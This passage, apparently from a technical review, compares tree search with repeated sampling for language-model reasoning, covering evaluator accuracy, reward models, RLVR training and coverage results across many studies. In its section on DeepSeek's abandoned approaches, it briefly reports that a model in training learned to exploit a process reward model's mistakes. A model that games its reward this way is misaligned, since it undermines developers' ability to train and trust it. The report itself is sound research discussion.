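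The experiments on VGB are small. In one, a model with half a billion parameters had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". The standard method rules out any token containing an "e" and never goes back, so it can get stuck in a phrase with no natural ending. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's text more coherent than the standard method's across a wide range of settings. In another experiment, on completing sequences of brackets, VGB achieved a better combination of accuracy and variety than alternatives that used about the same number of model queries. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of VGB's benefits require extra computation. None of these tasks resembles a long mathematical argument, so the case for VGB on such problems is still mainly theoretical.

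### Counting selection in bits

We can use bits to compare how much different methods can achieve by selection. Making an answer twice as likely takes one bit, and making it $2^b$ times as likely takes $b$ bits. The right answer to the ten-step problem has probability 0.0000059, so making it certain takes $\log_2 169{,}000$, or 17.4 bits, which is 1.74 bits per step.

Even with a perfect evaluator, best-of-N can make an answer at most $N$ times as likely, a gain of $\log_2 N$ bits. It can only return an answer that appears among the $N$ samples, and an answer with probability $p$ appears with probability at most $Np$. With 100 samples, the limit is 6.6 bits.

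A tree can apply the same limit at every level and add up the results. If the program samples $n$ steps at each of $D$ levels and keeps one, the limit is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{D} \log_2 n = D \log_2 n.$$

In the ten-step problem, 40 proposals can make four complete chains or four candidates at each level of a tree. Choosing among the four chains, as best-of-N does, gives at most 2 bits, while choosing one candidate at each level gives up to 20. With a perfect checker, the tree succeeds when every group of four contains the right step, which has probability $(1 - 0.7^4)^{10}$, or 6.4%, compared with 0.002% for the four chains. The tree's gain over a single chain is 13.4 bits, which is below its limit because a group that contains the right step more than once helps no more than a group that contains it once.

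How much selection helps depends on the evaluator. In the table above, the good checker raises the probability of a right step from 0.3 to 0.79, a gain of 1.4 bits per step, or 14 over the whole solution. The poor one supplies 0.38 bits per step, or 3.8 in total. The goal test has to supply the remaining bits by rejecting finished solutions, which takes about ten passes with the good checker and 12,000 with the poor one. An evaluator that chooses at random supplies no bits, however large the tree is, and one that consistently prefers wrong steps supplies a negative number.

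### What the proposer leaves out

Coverage curves show how often the model produces a whole solution, and so how much there might be for selection to find. Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that coverage often follows the formula

$$c \approx \exp(a k^b),$$

where $k$ is the number of samples and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, both negative when coverage grows with $k$. On many tasks, coverage rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of $k$ over several orders of magnitude. On a set of real software issues, it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Some curves didn't fit the formula well, including one for formal proofs, and all of them come from models that predate today's training for long reasoning.

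If coverage is still rising after thousands of samples, some solutions are rare but possible. A typical one could be a chain of moderately likely steps, which search could help with, or it could depend on one improbable step, and the curve doesn't show which. The steps may also be wrong. Coverage of the MATH problems by Pythia-160M, a very small model, rose from 0.27% to 57% with 10,000 samples, but many of those successes were probably lucky, since a nonsensical argument can end in the right number. Brown and colleagues checked 105 successful chains from the much stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics and found that more than 90% were sound. Lucky answers are therefore mainly a concern with weak models, but a search that judges steps can't reproduce them.

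Proposals can also be too similar to offer a real choice. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined a beam search on GSM8K in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote 20 continuations from each state. They turned each continuation into a vector representing its meaning. Most pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. States with more similar continuations tended to lead to fewer distinct final answers.

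The 0.95 probably overstates the repetition, because two solutions to the same word problem share most of their vocabulary, even when a single different digit makes one right and the other wrong. The results of searching less are better evidence. Huang and colleagues' method measures how much the proposed next steps differ, and where they differ little, it keeps fewer of them and expands each one less. In the most extreme case, an MCTS run with Qwen3-32B on mathematics problems, this cut tokens per problem from about 134,000 to 14,000, while accuracy went from 88% to 89%. With Llama 3.1 8B and beam search on GSM8K, it saved only 17% of the tokens, and accuracy fell by about one point.

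Near-duplicate proposals can still be independent draws; they show that the model's distribution at that point is concentrated on one step. Search adds nothing if that step is right. If it is wrong, the right step has a low probability, and the problem begins to resemble one that depends on a single improbable idea. The evaluator also has no meaningful choice among twenty versions of the same step, so selection at that level of the tree adds no information.

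Brown and colleagues varied their samples only through temperature, and suggest that other sources of variety might work better. One possibility is a propose prompt, which asks the model for a list of next steps. Suppose only three steps are plausible at each point, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second is correct. Three independent samples include it 66% of the time, while a list of three different steps always does. Over ten levels with a perfect checker, drawing three independent samples at each level would lead to a solution 1.5% of the time, and using lists would do so every time. Real lists won't be as complete, but asking for alternatives also changes the distribution, so it can bring up a step that the model would almost never write when simply continuing a solution.

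On Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts used a propose prompt, while the 100 chains it was compared with were independent samples from an ordinary prompt. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from more varied proposals and not from the evaluator. One could separate the two effects by generating lists of next steps with the same propose prompt and picking a step at random from each list.

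## Search against repeated sampling at equal cost

In theory, the value of search depends mostly on the evaluator. Only experiments can show whether real evaluators are good enough. Many published comparisons give search more compute than sampling, or judge the two methods' answers differently, so each experiment's set-up matters as much as its result.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives tree search and repeated sampling the same total compute, including the compute used by the evaluator. Suppose a beam search keeps four partial solutions and samples eight next steps from each, on a problem that takes ten steps. It generates 320 steps, as many as 32 complete answers contain, but the evaluator scores all 320 partial solutions, whereas best-of-32 needs only 32 scores. If scoring takes as much compute as generating a step, the search uses 640 units and best-of-32 uses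 352, so the search should be compared with best-of-58 instead.

Measuring time instead of compute usually favours sampling, because independent answers can be generated in parallel, while a tree search has to wait for the scores at each depth before it can select which branches to extend.

A fair comparison also requires both methods to use the same final selector, the rule that picks one answer from the finished candidates. If a study reports coverage for both methods, it assumes a perfect selector, which favors the method with more varied answers. If the search uses a well-trained evaluator and the samples go to a majority vote, the study partly measures the evaluator. Wei and colleagues want researchers to report compute in a standard form, so that readers can at least compare costs.

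### How accurate the evaluator has to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) kept the proposer fixed and varied the evaluator. CodeLlama-13B, an open code model, wrote database queries for the Spider and Bird benchmarks and short Python programs for GSM8K. They compared best-of-5, revision of a program for up to ten rounds, and a form of MCTS in which each step was one clause of a query or one line of Python. Evaluators had done poorly on unfinished programs in early trials, so the tree search had the model complete each partial program and then scored the completions.

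The simulated evaluator looked up a program's true score in the answer key and reported it with a set probability, such as 80%. Otherwise, it reported the opposite. Tree search did worse than both other methods when the evaluator's accuracy was 80% or below, and began to beat them at 90%.

One reason is that the tree gives each step the highest score of any completion that starts with it. Suppose five completions of a bad step are all wrong, and the evaluator mistakes each one for a correct program 20% of the time. The step then gets a top score 67% of the time, or 41% if the error rate is 10%. The tree runs this risk at every step, while best-of-5 runs it once per problem.

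Chen and colleagues then measured how often real models scored a correct program above a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B, shown the result of running the program | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown the result of running the program | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

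The first row covers self-evaluation, which was close to chance on database queries. Models judged queries much better when they were given the results of running them. With those results, CodeLlama-13B judged queries better than GPT-4 Turbo did without them.

As an evaluator, GPT-3.5 Turbo with execution results came close to the 90% threshold on both query benchmarks, but tree search still had almost no advantage over best-of-5. Tree search solved 66.0% of the Spider problems, compared with 67.0% for best-of-5, and 22.7% of the Bird problems, compared with 22.3%. On GSM8K, tree search solved 51.0% and best-of-5 solved 47.6%, but tree search ran on only 100 of the 500 problems and the difference wasn't statistically significant. With a perfect evaluator, tree search solved more of the Spider problems than best-of-5, 76.2% compared with 71.0%.

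None of these comparisons gave the methods equal time. Tree search was 10 to 20 times slower than the others. On Bird, with the improved GPT-3.5 Turbo evaluator, it took 263 seconds per question, compared with 18 for best-of-5. With a perfect evaluator, best-of-N accuracy equals coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct sample, which grows as samples are added. The tree's five-point win on Spider might well disappear if sampling had the same time. The simulated evaluator also made its mistakes independently, while real evaluators tend to repeat theirs, which is worse for search. The 90% threshold is therefore probably too low for a search that has to justify its extra time.

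### Budget and difficulty

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, came much closer to a fair comparison. They ran PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 problems from MATH and evaluated its solutions with a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score the steps of a solution. Beam search and best-of-N had the same generation budget, up to the equivalent of 256 complete answers. Both used the same final selector, which added up the PRM's scores for each distinct answer and returned the answer with the highest total. The budget didn't include the PRM's compute, which is higher in beam search.

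Beam search was clearly better on small budgets. As the budget grew, its advantage shrank, and it often fell below best-of-N.

The average combines very different results on easy and hard problems. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget increased. In the third and fourth groups, it consistently beat best-of-N. In the hardest group, no method made much progress, perhaps because the solutions needed steps the model almost never proposed.

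The losses on easy problems seem to come from flaws in the PRM. Some searches ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long. A search that optimizes the PRM's score more strongly also finds more solutions that the PRM scores too highly. Lookahead search, which continues each candidate for a few steps before scoring it, generally did worst for the compute it used.

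Choosing the best method for each difficulty group nearly outperformed best-of-N with a quarter as many generations, for example 16 instead of 64. But estimating each problem's difficulty took 2,048 samples, which that count leaves out. The approach saves compute only if difficulty can be estimated with much less of it.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found the same reversal with two open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They tested a PRM and an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. The table shows beam search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on the five official difficulty levels of MATH.

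| Evaluator and number of finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

To find out why, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that used the outcome value model to keep eight of 64 partial solutions at each step. They counted a partial solution as valid if at least one of several completions of it reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark, the search had valid partial solutions at some step and discarded all of them. In the rest, the proposer did not produce a valid one.

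They also tried drawing the eight survivors at random, with higher-scored candidates more likely to survive. In the most random version, the highest-scored candidate was only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as the lowest-scored, if scores run from 0 to 1. Yet this version kept at least one valid partial solution more often than keeping the eight highest-scored candidates did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K and 6.1 on MATH. When the evaluator's training had excluded Level 5 problems, the improvement on those problems was 11.2 points. This may be partly because the eight highest-scored candidates are often versions of the same step, so one misjudgement affects them all.

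The comparison in the table favors search because Yu and colleagues matched the two methods by the number of finished solutions. Their beam search tried eight candidates for every step it kept, so each of its solutions took about as much compute as eight samples. On MATH with the outcome value model, sampling had already overtaken search when each method produced four solutions. Eight samples would almost certainly have beaten a single beam, so at equal compute search would lose even the advantage it had at the smallest budget.

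Measuring coverage favours sampling. Beam search concentrates on a few lines of reasoning, so its 32 solutions are similar, while 32 independent samples are more likely to include a rare right answer. That answer is useful to someone who can run a test or a proof checker, but an imperfect selector may miss it. This difference in measure probably explains much of the conflict with the results of Snell and colleagues, who made both methods return a single answer and found that search helped on fairly hard problems.

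### Results on 23 datasets

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) used a real selector on a much wider range of mathematics. Its 23 datasets, which it calls "problems", range from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics. The proposer was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and a PRM from the same family guided the searches and picked the best of eight samples.

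| Method | Tokens generated | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 82 million | 72.7% |
| Greedy search, six candidates per step | 56 million | 71.6% |
| Greedy search, adaptive number of candidates | 90 million | 70.5% |
| Beam search | 210 million | 71.9% |
| MCTS | 894 million | 71.2% |
| At least one of eight samples right | 82 million | 79.8% |

Neither beam search nor MCTS differed significantly from best-of-8. However, the significance test treated each dataset as one observation, so it had only 23 pairs of scores. Some of those scores are very noisy. Judging by the percentages, two of the datasets contain only 14 questions each, so one question changes the score by about seven percentage points.

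Beam search scores on average 0.8 points lower than best-of-8, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about −2.8 to +1.1. The data are therefore consistent with an improvement of one point, but not of five. MCTS has a low average because of one dataset, a set of science questions called MMLU-STEM, on which it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. This looks more like a technical fault than a failure of search, since the gap on every other dataset is at most about 14 points. On the remaining 22 datasets, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%, with an interval for the difference from about −2 to +3.

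But beam search used about 2.5 times as many tokens as best-of-8, and MCTS about 11 times as many. The adaptive greedy search came closest to matching best-of-8's token use. It samples next steps until the expected improvement in the PRM's score no longer justifies another sample. It generated 10% more tokens than best-of-8 and scored 2.2 points lower, a statistically significant difference.

The PRM was less reliable early in a solution. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-8 used only the score at the end, so it did not depend on the less reliable early scores. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one proposer with one PRM, so a better evaluator could change the result.

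### Spending a fixed budget better

The strongest case for search comes from 2026 studies that change how it allocates its budget. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters by testing two existing versions of Tree of Thoughts on MATH and GSM8K problems, with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens per problem.

One version, based on MCTS, often ran out of tokens before it finished a solution. With Llama 3.1 8B, it produced a complete answer to only 26% of the MATH problems when given 3,000 tokens, and to 69% when given 10,000. The other version saves tokens by merging steps with similar meanings, and permanently discards the unexplored branches below a merged step. It produced an answer to 67% of the problems with the smallest budget, but it used only about 2,000 tokens however many were available, because it ran out of states to extend. With a smaller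 Llama model on GSM8K, 1,308 of 1,319 searches ended this way. Mahila and colleagues didn't test repeated sampling, so their results show how tree searches waste a budget but not whether sampling would have used it better.

Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, did include repeated sampling. Their version of MCTS explores widely at first and concentrates on finishing solutions as its tokens run out. It picks the child $s$ of a state $p$ with the highest value of

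$$\frac{\tilde W(s)}{m_s} + \rho\,c\,P(s)\sqrt{\frac{\ln m_p}{m_s}}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{budget}},$$

where $m_s$ and $m_p$ are the numbers of states in the branches below $s$ and $p$, $P(s)$ favours children with high initial scores, and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. The first term is the branch's average score, plus a bonus for deep, unfinished solutions that grows as the budget shrinks. The second is the usual exploration bonus multiplied by $\rho$, the share of the budget left.

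In the earlier MCTS example, child A had an average reward of 0.7 over seven visits and child B had 0.5 over three, and the standard rule picked B. If the branch sizes equal those visit counts, $cP = 1$ for both children, and the depth bonus is left out, the new rule also picks B at the start but switches to A once about a third of the budget is used. A similar rule makes the program less likely to add new branches late in the search.

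Each method ran at three budgets, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 output tokens per problem, and the same reward model picked the final answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three budgets on the hardest level of MATH and on AIME, a school mathematics competition.

| Model and test | Repeated sampling | Standard MCTS | Budget-guided MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
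| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 32B, MATH | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 32B, AIME | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Standard MCTS did worse than repeated sampling in five of the six rows, but the budget-guided version beat it in all six. Counting each of the three budgets separately, the budget-guided version was ahead of repeated sampling in 14 of 18 comparisons, tied in three and behind in one. The improvements are small, since one problem is worth 1.7 points on the 60-problem AIME set, but consistent enough to take seriously.

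But the budget didn't include the reward model's compute. The reward model has seven billion parameters, and two of the three proposers are about that size. The tree called it for every new step, while sampling called it once per complete answer. If this doubled the compute that search used relative to sampling, the fair comparison would be search at 10,000 tokens against sampling at 20,000, and search would be ahead in only two of the six rows. So the result shows that search can do more with the same number of output tokens, but not yet that it does more with the same amount of compute.

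Miyamoto and colleagues also report larger gains on 120 physics questions, where budget-guided MCTS with Qwen2.5 7B scored 24.6% and repeated sampling 14.7%. They had no reward model for physics, so they completed each partial solution five times and scored it by the share of completions that matched the answer key. Users don't have an answer key, so the result is weak evidence about practical use. It does suggest how valuable a better evaluator would be, because even standard MCTS, which usually lost on mathematics, reached 23.7% when partial solutions were scored this way.

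In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) started from a version of MCTS modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. This search became less accurate at large budgets because it kept returning to the same few steps, so they changed how it divides its attempts between possible next steps.

Their replacement uses Gumbel sampling and sequential halving. Gumbel sampling adds a particular kind of random noise to each step's log-probability and keeps the steps with the highest totals. This amounts to drawing several different steps at random, favoring the likelier ones. In each round, sequential halving divides that round's attempts equally among the remaining steps and then drops the worse half, so a step with a lucky early score can't use up the whole budget. With eight steps and 24 attempts, each step gets one attempt in the first round, the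 best four get two each in the second, and the best two get four each in the third.

The proposer was Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned separately for each task. A value network trained on the same task scored the states and, for best-of-32 sampling, chose among the 32 samples.

| Task and tokens per problem | Best-of-32 | AlphaZero-style search | Sequential halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 500–2,000 | – | 56.0% | 55.1% |
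| GSM8K, 3,500 | 53.4% | – | – |
| GSM8K, 6,000–8,000 | – | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K, 16,000–18,000 | – | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, 200–2,000 | – | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game of 24, 2,500 | 54.1% | – | – |
| Game of 24, 2,000–4,000 | – | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game of 24, 4,000–6,000 | – | 82.9% | 85.3% |

Both searches beat best-of-32 with fewer tokens, by about two points on GSM8K and by 17 to 20 points on Game of 24. Sequential halving helped only at larger budgets, where it prevented the decline. Removing sequential halving from one GSM8K set-up lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, while removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7 points.

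These are the clearest wins for search at a similar token count, but the reward used in the evaluation needs checking. The search passes the environment's reward for each finished solution back up the tree. If that reward was a true test of correctness during the evaluation, as it was when the value network was trained, the search had a goal test that best-of-32 lacked. The token counts also exclude the computation used by the value network, which has to read every new step.

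### When search wins

Sampling is hard to beat when a reliable goal test exists and the compute budget is large, because it has no evaluator that could discard a branch that would have worked. Without a goal test, search has its best chance on problems of moderate difficulty, provided its evaluator can identify the right steps. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) compares two ways of scoring partial solutions in the same beam search. With perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, going from one beam to four left a Qwen model's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of a Llama model by 5.4 points and a Mistral model by 3.9. With PRM scores, the same change raised accuracy by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points respectively. Because the baseline is a single beam, these results show that the evaluator matters, but not that search uses the extra compute better than repeated sampling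 would.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) claims a fundamental theoretical advantage for beam search over best-of-N when the search uses the model's own probabilities, estimated from sampled continuations, and an external reward model scores only complete answers. In experiments, however, *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy stayed flat or fell as beams widened, even though wider beams used more tokens.

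A well-designed search can score a few points higher than repeated sampling in mathematics when both use roughly the same number of tokens, but this gain could shrink or disappear once the evaluator's compute is counted. The only gap above 15 points at similar token counts is on Game of 24, where partial solutions are unusually easy to judge.

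## What a wrapper adds to models trained to reason

Most of the models in these comparisons wrote a solution straight through and rarely revised a step. Since late 2024, developers have trained models that try an approach, check it and abandon it if it fails, all within one long chain of thought. If a model already does some of the searching, an outside program may have less to add.

### Search inside one chain of thought

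The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody grades the individual steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of its R1 model, it sampled 16 attempts per question and compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

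$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, ignoring a small reward for correct formatting. Each right attempt then gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training raises or lowers the probability of their text accordingly. If all 16 are wrong, there is no right attempt to reinforce.

During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer and began to include checks and new attempts. In one example, the model squares both sides of an equation, works on the result, writes "Wait, wait", and goes back to the original equation. This resembles depth-first search, except that the model proposes, evaluates and backtracks in a single text. No code tracks untried steps, and the abandoned work stays in the context.

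Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, work out when abandoning an approach should help. Suppose a problem has $m$ possible approaches. One succeeds with probability $\theta_{\text{hi}}$ per attempt, and the others succeed with probability $\theta_{\text{lo}}$. The model starts with the good approach with probability $p$. After one failed attempt, switching to another approach at random beats trying the same one again if

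$$\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{1-\theta_{\text{lo}}}{(m-1)(1-\theta_{\text{hi}})}.$$

With three approaches and success rates of 0.6 and 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.125, so switching helps whenever $p$ is below 0.53. Switching can help even a model that starts with the best approach half the time, because a failure suggests that it started with a worse one. Choraria and colleagues didn't test this on real chains, since a "wait" may signal either a change of approach or more rumination.

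R1 also writes more on harder problems. In a test on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It solved 61.8% overall, using an average of 8,793 tokens. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 of its answers barely helped, even though the 16 answers together used about 11,400 tokens. R1 and GPT-4o differ in more than their training method, so R1-Zero's improvement over its own starting point is better evidence for the effect of RLVR.

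A wrapper can still add something. On AIME 2024, R1 was right 79.8% of the time with a single attempt and 86.7% of the time with a majority vote, and at least one of 64 attempts was correct on 90.0% of the problems. The competition has 30 problems, so a perfect evaluator choosing among those 64 attempts would get only one more problem right than the vote. To gain more, a search would have to solve problems that all 64 attempts missed.

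### Using a tree in training

DeepSeek tried both Monte Carlo tree search and process reward models early in the R1 project and gave up on them. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model marked its reasoning steps with tags, and a value model guided the tree search for answers to training problems. DeepSeek then trained both models on the results and repeated the process.

DeepSeek's tree search ran into two obstacles. First, text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and capping the number of branches at each node could leave the search stuck in a local optimum. Second, a value model guided every step, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a good one. AlphaGo depended on a value model that kept improving, which DeepSeek couldn't reproduce with text.

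With process reward models (PRMs), the intermediate steps of general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check for correctness. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labelling didn't scale. The model in training also learned to exploit the PRM's mistakes, so the PRM would have needed repeated retraining.

This account gives no scores, and DeepSeek says that its failures don't show that the methods can't work. It also accepts that a PRM can help rerank answers or guide a search, and that MCTS can improve results at inference with an already trained value model. So DeepSeek rejected a way of training models, not search around a finished model.

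Other attempts to use search in training have had mixed results. *DeepSearch* (2025) built MCTS into the RLVR training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It reports an average of 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, a record for that size at the time, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. But when Choraria and colleagues collected training attempts for Qwen3 1.7B, the base model's best validation accuracy was 16% with tree search and 27% with ordinary sampling. A version that had already been trained further reached 59% with tree search and 61% with ordinary sampling. They hadn't tuned the search for training, and the validation set had only 128 problems.

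Another option is to teach the model to write the tree itself. Kim, Doo and Seo (2026), in *TSLM*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on complete search trees, including the failed branches. At each state, the model lists several next steps and marks each one as viable, a dead end or the goal. As with a propose prompt, the steps already listed are in its context when it writes the next one. A program then copies each viable branch into a separate context and has the model continue from there. The model still both proposes and evaluates steps, but it learned to do both from examples.

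Kim and colleagues compared this with training on single correct solutions and with training on the whole search written out as one long text. They also ran Tree of Thoughts around the model trained on single solutions and counted a problem as solved if any of the first 100 finished states was right.

| Task | Single solution | Search as one text | TSLM | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 17.0% | 47.0% | 100% | 32.0% |
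| Grid navigation, larger than in training | 33.0% | 81.1% | 91.5% | 42.7% |
| GSM8K | 55.8% | 55.9% | 61.6% | 62.3% |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third columns. Both models learned from search traces, but TSLM kept the branches in separate contexts, while the other model had to continue with all its failed attempts in its context. The comparison suggests that an outside program can help just by removing abandoned work from the context.

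TSLM's 100% on Game of 24 is less impressive than it looks, partly because a "single attempt" explores a whole tree. A program can also generate complete search trees for that puzzle, so the model learned to imitate an exhaustive search. On GSM8K, where complete trees weren't available, its lead over ordinary training was about six points. The method also puts the goal into the model's weights, so a new target number would probably require new training data.

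### Whether training narrows the options

RLVR makes right answers more common, but it could also remove some that a wrapper might have found. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the coverage of models before and after this training. Its mathematics experiments mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, on six benchmarks.

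The trained models did better with one sample, but given tens or hundreds of samples, the original models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. With 128 samples, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the mathematics problems in Minerva than its trained version.

For example, suppose the original model solves one problem with probability 0.05 and another with probability 0.02, and training raises the first probability to 0.6 but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 3.5% to 30%. But the trained model's coverage can never exceed 50%, because it never solves the second problem. The original model's coverage exceeds 50% at 21 samples and reaches 96% at 128.

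*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects that some of this coverage comes from guessing, because when answers are numbers, a model with enough attempts will hit some of them by chance. It proposes counting a problem as covered only if at least a share $\tau$ of the model's answers to it are right. With $\tau$ at 10%, the trained model in the example covers one problem and the original model covers none. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that RLVR encourages sound reasoning as well as right final answers.

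Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the chains of thought. The original model solved 25 GSM8K problems at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one chain was sound. The same was true of five out of six similarly hard AIME problems, leaving out one ambiguous case. These samples are small, but the original models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. So guessing probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

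The original model's wider coverage is an advantage if the user has a reliable goal test, but otherwise the trained model is usually the better choice.

Later work mostly agrees that standard RLVR can reduce coverage, but not that it must. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that trained models lost more solvable questions than they gained over whole benchmarks. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that the range of solvable problems shrinks at first and can expand with longer training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the original model had failed with 256 samples became solvable, while further training caused the model to lose others. When training updates came only from problems with no successes in eight attempts, coverage at 256 samples rose above the original model's.

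*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) attributes the losses to problems that the original model can solve but usually gets wrong. It proposes that training can settle on a common wrong approach before a rare right one has been sampled. This is plausible given the group sizes. If a right answer has probability 0.01, a group of 16 attempts contains none 85% of the time.

Outside help can counteract this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave models a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond their limits, then continued with reinforcement learning. Accuracy with one sample and coverage with 256 samples both rose above the original level in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This fits an earlier finding by Yue and colleagues that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by training on a stronger model's solutions. According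 to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the current consensus is that the outcome depends on how close the original model is to solving a task.

### Depth or breadth

A narrower model might need a different kind of search. If its samples all follow much the same approach, drawing more of them adds little, and refining one may be a better use of compute. Choraria and colleagues analyse a program that spends a share $\alpha$ of its attempts on finding the best approach and the rest on using it. If the best approach succeeds with probability $\theta^*$ and an average sample with probability $\bar\theta$, this beats independent sampling only when

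$$\alpha \le 1 - \frac{\log(1-\bar\theta)}{\log(1-\theta^*)}.$$

With success rates of 0.3 and 0.1 and a budget of 16 attempts, the program can use up to 11 for exploration. If the model takes the best approach 30% of the time, nine attempts are enough to find it with 95% probability. If it takes that approach 10% of the time, the program would need 29 attempts, more than the whole budget. The calculation assumes that the program recognises the best approach when it finds it.

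The test covered eight versions of three model families on 1,024 of the hardest problems from the mathematics set DeepMath. The baseline was coverage with 16 independent answers. The search generated 32 short openings of under 256 tokens, kept six that differed from each other, and completed them. It used the rest of its 16 attempts to refine failed answers in one of two ways. One method branched from a failed answer at tokens where the model had been uncertain, and the other had the model criticise a failed answer and write a new one.

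| Model | 16 independent answers | Branching at uncertain tokens | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 90.0% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, instruct | 91.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, RLVR | 68.9% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 85.1% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B, instruct | 68.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B, RLVR | 72.0% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron 3 30B, base | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
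| Nemotron 3 30B, post-trained | 49.9% | 64.4% | 69.4% |

Choraria and colleagues conclude that refinement helps models with low diversity and often harms base models, whose answers vary more. The table supports the claim about low-diversity models better than the one about base models. Refinement helped every model that had been through further training, though the gain was less than a point for Qwen instruct, which had been further trained to follow instructions. It harmed two of the three base models but improved the OLMo one by up to 5.7 points.

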